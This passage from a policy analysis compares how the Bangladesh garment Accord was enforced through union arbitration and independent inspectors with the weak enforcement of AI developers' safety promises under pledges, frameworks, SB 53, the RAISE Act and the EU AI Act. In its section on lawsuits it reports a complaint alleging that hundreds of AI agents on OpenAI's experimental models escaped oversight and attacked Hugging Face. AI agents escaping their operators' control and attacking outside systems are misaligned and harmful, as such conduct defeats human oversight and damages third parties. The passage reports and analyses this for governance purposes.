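This compromise follows the text of the Accord fairly closely, but it weakened the penalty. Most brands had signed because they feared for their reputations, and a brand accused of breaking the agreement could now settle without its customers finding out. A factory owner who fell behind on repairs had no such protection, since the Accord published inspection reports and repair plans under the factory's name.

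### The settlements

The arbitrators set a hearing on the main claims for March 2018, and each side had to give the other certain documents by 21 November 2017. On 23 November the unions and the first brand suspended their case, including the deadlines for documents, and on 15 December they settled. The prospect of handing over internal records may have encouraged the brand to negotiate, but the published orders do not establish whether it did.

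IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) reports that, under the first settlement, the brand's suppliers would complete their repairs and "substantial funds" would be available, but it gives no sum. The second brand settled on 18 January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories. The other $300,000 went to a fund that supports the two federations' work on pay and conditions in supply chains.

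The $2 million comes to less than $13,400 per factory. That could pay for fire doors, but a factory that needed structural work would have had to find most of the money elsewhere.

IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that when the unions filed the second case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and all had at least one high-risk hazard. A year later, one supplier had gone from completing about half of its repairs to more than 90%. IndustriALL credits the arbitration and may be right, but this was only one factory out of more than 150, and repairs were also progressing at factories whose brands nobody had sued. Many of the brand's other suppliers were still at around 50%, while Accord factories as a whole had fixed 83% of the hazards from their first inspections.

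Both brands later met the terms of their settlements, and the arbitrators closed the cases on 17 July 2018.

### What the cases prove

The cases show that unions could use article 5 to bring a reluctant brand to arbitration, even though the article was poorly drafted and the committee was divided. They also show that a brand might pay a seven-figure sum to settle.

The settlements leave open what the brands had promised. Article 22 required terms that made repairs "financially feasible" for suppliers, but it was unclear whether a brand had to help a factory whose owner was rich enough to pay, or how much each brand owed if ten bought from the same factory. The unions and the brands exchanged expert reports but settled before an arbitrator answered either question. Arbitrators also never decided whether a brand could satisfy article 12 by sending its supplier stern letters, or whether they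 could order hazard pay, so a later union would have to argue all of these points from the beginning.

The process was also slow and expensive. The first case took 17 months to settle and just over two years to close, under a five-year agreement. If the March 2018 hearing had gone ahead, the award might well have arrived after the 2013 Accord expired that May. The unions paid €150,000 in deposits across the two cases towards the costs of the arbitrators and the PCA, and in the first case they and the brand agreed to split those costs equally. The unions' lawyers, from the large American firm Covington & Burling, worked for free. Unions that had to pay such a firm's normal rates might not have brought the cases.

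The unions appear to have taken few brands to arbitration since, but the clause may still have deterred brands from neglecting their obligations. After September 2017 every signatory knew that the unions could get past a tied vote, and after January 2018 every signatory knew what another brand had paid. Some brands may have chased their suppliers before anyone complained.

The less flattering explanation is that the unions could not afford another arbitration, and the brands knew this. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two explanations apart.

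The most useful evidence would be a count of the complaints that ended before arbitration. If brands often paid or pressed their suppliers soon after a union filed a petition, or merely threatened to, the arbitration clause was working out of public view. A count of the serious breaches that unions did not pursue would also help. If unions knew that many brands were ignoring overdue repairs but did not file against them, the cost of arbitration probably deterred unions more than the prospect of it deterred brands.

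A third test would compare the pace of repairs before and after the 2017 ruling. If brands feared arbitration, repairs should have sped up more at factories whose brands had been neglecting their duties than at factories whose brands were already meeting them. The Accord's staff could check this, but outsiders can't, because the links between brands and factories are confidential.

On the available evidence, the threat of arbitration was probably real for a large brand with a very bad record. It was likely much weaker for a brand with a mediocre record, because the unions could pursue only a few cases at a time and would have chosen the worst ones.

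### Repairing the dispute clause

Some of the Accord's strongest supporters agreed that its arbitration process needed improvement. Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* describes it as "overly expensive, time consuming and less-than-transparent in practice". This criticism carries some weight because it comes from people who want more agreements like the Accord.

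In June 2020 Global Labor Justice and three other labour-rights groups, including Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium, published arbitration clauses that unions and brands could copy into future contracts. International Labor Rights Forum's *Model Arbitration Clauses for the Resolution of Disputes Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020) presents the clauses as a response to experience under the Accord, with a faster timetable and lower costs. According to Eudeline's *A New Model Resolution System Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020), they cover many of the points that article 5 had left open, including the choice of law, the seat, how arbitrators are selected and what remedies they can order.

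The parties had already begun to change the Accord's arbitration clause in the 2018 agreement, which they drafted while the two cases were still running. The new clause specified Dutch law and put any arbitration in The Hague under the PCA. Before arbitration, a member of the Accord's staff would now investigate the complaint and recommend an outcome to the steering committee, and the parties could try mediation, according to the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021). The 2021 agreement added "an optional streamlined arbitration process" (International Accord, *Agreement on new, expanded Accord*), which became the standard process in the 2023 agreement.

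| | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigation and optional mediation | Not in the clause | Yes | Yes |
| Committee's deadline | 21 days | In a separate procedure | In a separate procedure |
| Governing law | None chosen | Dutch | Dutch |
| Seat | None chosen | The Hague | The Hague |
| Administrator | None chosen | PCA | PCA |

Under the International Accord (2023), a single arbitrator hears the case, which should cost less than the three who heard the earlier cases. The arbitrator follows International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2023), which date from July 2021 and cite the two Accord cases as a reason for new rules. If the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator within 14 days of receiving a proposal, the PCA appoints one. The final award is due within 180 days of the start of the case, unless the PCA extends the deadline. In the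 first Accord case, the parties still lacked a full set of arbitrators after 180 days.

Under the rules, the losing side normally pays the costs of the arbitration. This could worry a union with a small budget, but the arbitrator can divide the costs differently after considering the public interest and what each side can afford. Each side normally pays its own lawyers. The two sides' deposits can be unequal, and the arbitrator must make sure deposits do not become an undue obstacle to taking part.

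A union can now ask the arbitrator, before the final award, for a temporary order to prevent imminent harm, with a fine if the brand disobeys. If a brand withholds documents, the arbitrator can assume that they would have hurt its case, or make the brand prove that it complied.

The parties' names are now public by default, along with the main documents and the award. A brand can still ask the arbitrator to hide its identity, but it has to show a legitimate interest in doing so. If these rules had applied in 2017, the two brands would have found it harder to stay anonymous.

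Under the new rules, the parties also agree in advance to treat their dispute as commercial, because some countries, including the United States, apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes. Without this provision, a brand that lost an arbitration about fire doors might have told an American court that the case was about labour rights and that the treaty didn't apply.

These changes should make arbitration a more credible threat, but they will also make the number of cases hard to interpret. More claims would suggest that cost had deterred the unions, while fewer might mean either that brands had become more careful or that the unions still found the process too expensive.

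The 2023 clause may also let a brand argue again that a tied vote is not a decision, unless the separate dispute procedure covers ties. The clause requires the steering committee to "issue a decision on the merits" if the parties cannot reach a solution, and it allows an appeal from that decision. But unions and brands still have equal numbers of seats, and the clause does not state what happens if they tie. A brand making this argument would probably lose, because the 2017 reasoning applies equally to the new wording, but the 2017 ruling does not bind later arbitrators. The drafters could have prevented this argument by adding that a complaint goes to arbitration if the committee has not resolved it by a fixed date.

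## Which AI safety promises can be enforced today

As of December 2026, public authorities can enforce some AI safety promises, but the people who would suffer if a developer broke them can enforce hardly any. Anyone who thinks a developer has broken a promise must first find out whether it binds the company, whereas a union that thought a brand had broken the Accord already knew which contract to rely on and whom to file against.

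### Pledges that nobody can enforce

The voluntary pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. When Apple became the sixteenth company to make them in July 2024, the White House (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". That announcement is now on an archive site that the government no longer updates. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are also voluntary. The UK and Republic of Korea governments asked for thresholds clear enough to assess whether a company had breached them, but they did not assign anyone outside the companies to make that assessment.

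On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has little in common with the Bangladesh Accord apart from the name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed that developers should have internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had specified who would check the companies' work.

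The agreement creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The federal government can also examine some models before release, but only with their developers' consent. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several developers for early access, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order the following month gave these reviews a more formal basis but left them voluntary (Fortune, 2026).

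### How developers rewrite their own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and amended the new text four times in the next five months.

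Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and even its own published safety goals are "not hard commitments". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also says this situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had been tested.

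An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic would still hold back. These cases depend on a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, it also promises to delay until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This is arguably the most likely case, and Anthropic would face the most commercial pressure to go ahead in it. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to Anthropic.

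Later amendments strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the trustees who choose some of its directors the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but guaranteed access to the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that the research threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says this better reflects the threshold's purpose, which may be true, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. The board approves such changes after consulting the trustees and doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the company.

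GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research centre, argues that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of retaining commitments it will not follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says that one of the original goals was to force developers to work urgently on safety. A deadline puts much less pressure on a company's staff if the company can cancel it.

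A company can also do more than it has promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may prove more valuable than many written commitments, but an outsider who thought Anthropic had ended it too soon would have no contract to enforce.

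OpenAI has made similar changes. Its first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion and set the highest threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped this category and kept three others, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

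Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser version of this clause. The company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

The garment brands had the same worry about competitors, and the 2012 memorandum's four-signature rule meant that none had to act alone. But once a brand had signed the 2013 Accord, it could not use Walmart's absence as an excuse to avoid repairs. The AI developers have instead made some of their duties depend on what competitors do later, and each developer judges for itself what the others are doing.

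### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

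The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It normally has 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. Every three months it must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

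California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, publish required documents or report incidents, or that make certain false statements about risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

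Under SB 53, California punishes a developer for breaking its safety framework but largely lets the developer decide what goes into it. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a good reason to promise less. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* contrasts SB 53 with a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

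OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by separating their legal promises from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53. Its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate documents. If Anthropic broke the policy, California would have to show that the company had also broken those documents or made a false statement that the law covers.

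OpenAI's legal framework commits the company not to deploy a model until the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The framework also applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases.

Harmful manipulation, a subject OpenAI had dropped, has also partly returned. It is one of four risks in the legal framework, probably because the EU's code of practice requires companies to consider it, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and gives no detailed thresholds.

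The first public dispute over the framework began within months, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework sorts each risk into tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which does not include loss of control as a category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

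The Midas Project has a reasonable case, because an assessment under one framework does not show whether OpenAI followed another. OpenAI's best defence is probably the wording of its framework, which says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The company could argue that assigning a tier does not oblige it to publish one. This defence might still fail, because SB 53 separately requires a summary of the risk assessments that a company makes under its framework.

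Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, 10,000 times as much, in new funding that September. A penalty would still damage its reputation, but the fine itself would hardly affect a decision to release a model.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature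 first passed. Because the final text follows SB 53 closely, a developer that breaks its own framework will probably be liable in New York too.

The EU's AI Act carries much larger penalties. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

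A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

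The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. It cannot fine a company merely for breaking the company's own framework, but a breach would be useful evidence that the company had not controlled its risks as the Act requires.

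These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there has been little time for a major case. A company that builds its product on someone else's model has a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's maker. An ordinary person can send information but cannot make the Commission act.

### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' federal funding and called for a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or a court to override it. California was still monitoring AI companies' compliance with its laws in autumn 2026.

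Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that this makes strong federal AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. A Democratic Congress is also less likely to remove state rules without replacing them. But a compromise could cost states their power to regulate AI in return for a federal law that turns out to be weak.

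Some developers are asking for legislation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei also announced voluntary first steps by Anthropic towards these principles. A law would solve the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for weakening its policy, because it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, though it would be harder to apply to developers in China.

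### Suing over false safety claims

A company can break the law by lying about its safety even if it has no duty to make a safety promise. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The case concerns a July incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

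The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

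The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state has good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the July attack may have fallen well short of that. The nuisance law also lets a judge order OpenAI to remove the danger, which could matter much more to the company than a $1 million penalty under SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

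Bonta could also demand evidence before suing. In late September the state served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In a case about false claims, internal documents may show what the company knew when it reassured the public. The Accord's unions had no comparable power before they filed.

Federal regulators may follow. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was likely to escalate an investigation into OpenAI and other developers. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

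Securities law gives investors a similar claim. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

This threat may already have improved disclosure. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The day before the third version, Anthropic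 had said it would soon publish more about acceleration, but it seems to have disclosed the main fact first in the prospectus.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares but does little for anyone else. A company can also protect itself by disclosing risks frankly. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an investor could hardly claim later that the company had hidden the danger. The law may lead a company to describe a risk candidly while continuing to take it.

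### Promises in contracts

A large customer could make a developer's safety framework a condition of buying its services, which would put the customer in the position of a garment brand that can take its orders elsewhere. But developers' standard terms generally disclaim most guarantees and limit liability, and few customers are big enough to negotiate much better ones. Even a customer that got a safety clause could ignore a breach, as Walmart could with its supplier code. Under Anthropic's policy, a senior employee reviews major contracts for consistency with it, but this review gives the customer no right to enforce the policy.

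Investors can write safety conditions into private deals, though outsiders rarely see the terms. Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have another possible claim, because both are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders who together own at least 2% of such a company can sue over how its directors balance the two. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A campaign group could conceivably raise $2 million, but it would probably lose the case, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless the decision is plainly unreasonable.

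Governments have had more bargaining power. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, so OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of its controlling non-profit could halt the release of a model. This is probably the closest an AI developer has come to the Accord, since OpenAI gave written undertakings to officials who could have blocked the restructuring. But a state rarely gets such an opportunity, and only the two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the terms.

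| Promise or duty | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Does the company pay for breaking its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Nobody | None | No |
| Voluntary safety frameworks | Nobody directly | None | No |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it is the framework required by law |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably |
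| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if it also breaks the Act |
| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation in public cases, plus court orders | Only if its conduct was unlawful, unfair or deceptive |
| Securities law on prospectuses | Investors and the federal securities regulator | Depends on investors' losses and the regulator's claims | Only if it misled investors |
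| Private contracts | The other party | Set by the contract | Only if the contract covers it |

### Whether outsiders should be able to sue

The new AI laws rely almost entirely on public authorities to enforce them. SB 53 lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but someone who is only worried about a model cannot sue over a breach of the framework. A person injured by a model could bring an ordinary claim for damages, but only after the harm happened.

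Critics can fairly call SB 53's dependence on the Attorney General a weakness. An attorney general has many other cases and may want to stay on good terms with a large local employer. The Midas Project found what it considered three violations and could do little more than publish them. The garment unions, by contrast, took two brands to arbitration even though half the steering committee had opposed them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that accountability requires information about a company's conduct, a body to which the company must justify it, and consequences if the justification fails. An outsider who reads a framework under SB 53 gets some of the information but depends on the Attorney General for everything else.

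There is also a good case for leaving enforcement to officials. The state can demand internal documents and pay its own lawyers, while the garment unions depended on a law firm that worked for free. If anyone could sue, competitors might use lawsuits to slow each other down, and courts might disagree about technical questions such as whether a model has passed a threshold. Developers would have even more reason to write vague frameworks.

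California's lawsuit suggests that a determined official can do more against a developer than most private claimants could. Relying on an attorney general is less reassuring in the long term, because the next one may have other priorities. The Accord fell between public enforcement and ordinary private claims, since a union could bring a case without first persuading a government to act.

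## Independent inspectors and outside model evaluators

Before a union could take a brand to arbitration over neglected repairs, someone had to establish what was wrong with the building. At Rana Plaza, social auditors were responsible for this, and they answered to whoever had hired them. The Accord's brands still paid for inspections but gave up control over who carried them out and what the reports contained.

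### The Accord's chief inspector

Under article 8 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, the steering committee appointed a safety inspector with expertise in fire and building safety. The inspector could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not "restrict or otherwise interfere with" the inspector's work, which included scheduling inspections and publishing reports. It could step in only if the inspector went beyond the agreed role or there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence.

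Article 9 let the inspector choose and direct the engineers, and set a target of inspecting every factory within two years. Under Article 10, a brand that already ran its own inspections could ask for them to count if it handed over the full findings. The inspector then decided whether the work was good enough. Even if it was, the factory needed at least one inspection by the inspector's own team.

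The inspector was not completely independent. The steering committee set the inspector's pay and reviewed their performance, and the brands funded the whole programme. In theory, the brands could have cut the pay of an inspector who caused them trouble, but only with support from a union or the neutral chair. Under the 2023 agreement, the International Accord's steering committee still selects and pays the chief safety officers, except where the rules for a particular country differ.

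### How the Alliance chose its inspectors

The Alliance also hired outside engineers. *Statement by Alliance Chair Ellen Tauscher* (Tauscher, 2014) reported in August 2014 that the Alliance had inspected all of its members' factories, nearly 600. Its staff hired and supervised seven auditing firms, which carried out most of these inspections. Firms working for a few brands had started the rest before the programmes agreed on a common standard. A committee of experts had to approve the brands' firms, and the Alliance's engineers reviewed their reports. The Alliance kept the inspections commissioned by three brands, adding to them where necessary, and ordered new ones where earlier inspections fell short.

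When the Alliance claimed its first 400 inspections, the Worker Rights Consortium objected that Walmart had carried out more than 200 of them itself before the Alliance began work, and that Gap and other members had done dozens more. Accord brands had also inspected more than 500 factories on their own after Rana Plaza, but the Accord left those inspections out of its total.

Both accounts could be accurate, since the Alliance's total had grown by about half by the time Tauscher wrote. They suggest that the programmes differed less in how they paid engineers than in who supervised them. Both programmes collected money from brands and used it to hire engineers centrally, at least for most inspections. But the Alliance's staff answered to a board the brands had appointed, and decided whether a member's own inspections counted. The Accord left that decision to an inspector the brands could not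 overrule.

### What the engineers checked

Engineers checked each factory's structure, fire safety and electrical systems against a common standard. The Accord, the Alliance and the government's inspection programme agreed on this standard in talks that the ILO arranged. It was based on the national building code, which the government had rarely enforced.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Initial Structural Integrity Assessment Report* (2014) describes an inspection of Aswad Composite Mills, a complex of six buildings with 1,861 occupants. The assessor found that the design documents for a three-storey steel building were incomplete, so nobody could confirm that it would withstand high winds or an earthquake. Its columns were rusting. Water tanks with no earthquake bracing stood on a roof slab with hairline cracks underneath. The factory had no plans showing how much weight each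 floor could bear, and nobody was responsible for preventing overloading. For each finding, the assessor cited a clause of the standard, assigned a priority and suggested a deadline.

The Aswad visit lasted three days, about as long as the TÜV audit at Rana Plaza. But the assessor examined only the structure, rather than compliance with a whole code of conduct, and used questions based on an engineering code. Even so, the Alliance stated in the report that the document was a non-exhaustive summary based on a limited sample and did not guarantee safety.

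Engineers could not test the concrete in every building during the first round of inspections, so the three programmes agreed on a strength to assume. Engineers used this figure to calculate whether the columns could carry their load. If the calculation showed a significant risk, they ordered more detailed work, including tests of the concrete.

### Whose reports counted

The programmes shared a common standard but did not immediately accept each other's reports. About 15% of the Accord's factories also supplied Alliance brands, according to *Bangladesh Safety Inspections* (Nova, 2014), a memo by the head of the Worker Rights Consortium. The Accord had planned to visit these factories last, to leave time for an agreement, but the Alliance inspected them first. In August 2014 the Accord decided to disregard any inspection that an Alliance brand had run. It would consider those that Alliance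 staff had directed, but would check them during follow-up visits.

Nova defended this policy with the case of the Sinha Knitting factory. VF, an American clothing company in the Alliance, had assumed a concrete strength above the agreed figure and given the building an "A". Engineers from a Bangladeshi university, working for another brand, had used the same numbers as VF and judged the building only marginally safe. The Accord's engineers then used the agreed figure and calculated that the columns might be overstressed enough to require an evacuation. Facing an evacuation, the owner produced strength tests from the time of construction. The concrete was much stronger than the engineers had assumed, and the building was safe.

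VF had therefore been right about the building only by luck, because its inspectors had never seen the tests. The case also shows the value of a cautious assumption, since the owner had withheld the data from every previous inspector and released it only when withholding it would have emptied the factory.

Tauscher replied that the Accord had accepted inspections that one of its own brands carried out before the common standard, and that it had never raised its concerns about methods with the Alliance. Article 10 weakens the first complaint, because it allowed such inspections if the Accord's inspector approved them. The second is fair if true, because engineers who find a dangerous error in someone else's calculations should tell them. Neither witness was neutral. Donaghey and Reinecke later wrote that the programmes recognised each other's audits at shared factories.

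### Sending factories to the closure panel

Engineers could find a factory unsafe, but only the labour ministry's inspector general could legally close it. In August 2014, for example, Accord engineers found severely overstressed columns at Newtech Apparels in Chittagong. Such cases went to a government Review Panel, and the Accord could seek an evacuation order (BBN, *Accord identifies "critical findings" on Newtech Apparels*, 2014).

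Donaghey and Reinecke give the early results:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 1,454 | 662 |
| Factories sent to the panel | 34 (2.3%) | 26 (3.9%) |
| Factories closed | 16 (1.1%) | 8 (1.2%) |

Four of the closed factories belonged to both programmes, so the total was 20. The Alliance sent a larger share of its factories to the panel, which suggests that its engineers were not generally lenient. The two programmes' closure rates were almost the same, as one might expect if their engineers used the same standard, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

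"Closed" is also a loose term. Donaghey and Reinecke mention that eight Accord factories shut, eight moved and 18 reopened after repairs. These add up to the 34 that went to the panel, so the 16 closures probably include the eight that moved. *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), a brief from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says closures are hard to count exactly because many owners closed only part of a factory or sent workers home temporarily.

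By March 2017 the programmes had together carried out 2,334 initial inspections, according to the brief. But they were then overseeing less than a third of the more than 7,100 factories that produced clothes for export. Many of the rest were small subcontractors with very little oversight.

### Why the Accord's engineers kept coming back

*Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* (James, Miles and colleagues, 2018) examines the Accord's inspections using its published figures and 23 interviews with 18 people, including Accord staff, union officials and representatives of brands and factory owners. International engineering firms did the initial inspections. The Accord then employed more than 100 engineers of its own, who made up to 500 follow-up inspections a month, enough to reach each factory every three or four months.

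James and colleagues report that nearly 120,000 safety defects had been found by October 2016, which is probably too high. Their table gives a total of 19,950 structural defects from initial inspections, but the categories in that row add up to only 10,190. If the categories are right, the overall total is about 109,000.

Inspectors found more than 31,000 of these defects on follow-up visits. Some were probably new, and the first engineers had presumably missed others, so a single visit would not have found them.

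The political scientist Richard Locke, who had studied private monitoring of factories, made an influential argument that policing suppliers against a code rarely works, partly because audits produce unreliable information, and that buyers should help factories solve their problems instead. James and colleagues drew on their findings to reply that earlier policing may have failed because nobody had paid for enough of it. The Accord's results fit this explanation, but the Accord also had a binding contract and public reports, so we can't tell from its record how much the extra engineers achieved on their own.

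The interviews have a similar weakness. Several respondents credited the Accord's legal force, but some of them worked for the Accord or the unions that had signed it, and some brands and representatives of factory owners declined to take part. James and colleagues also acknowledge that a count of defects does not prove that workers are safer. They write that proving this would require checking whether fires and collapses became significantly less common.

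Inspections have continued, and by 30 September 2026 the International Accord had recorded 76,804 of them in Bangladesh, more than 40 for each of the 1,766 factories it then covered.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an inspector comes from outside the garment industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants.

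Under the existing system, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements and made up the results.

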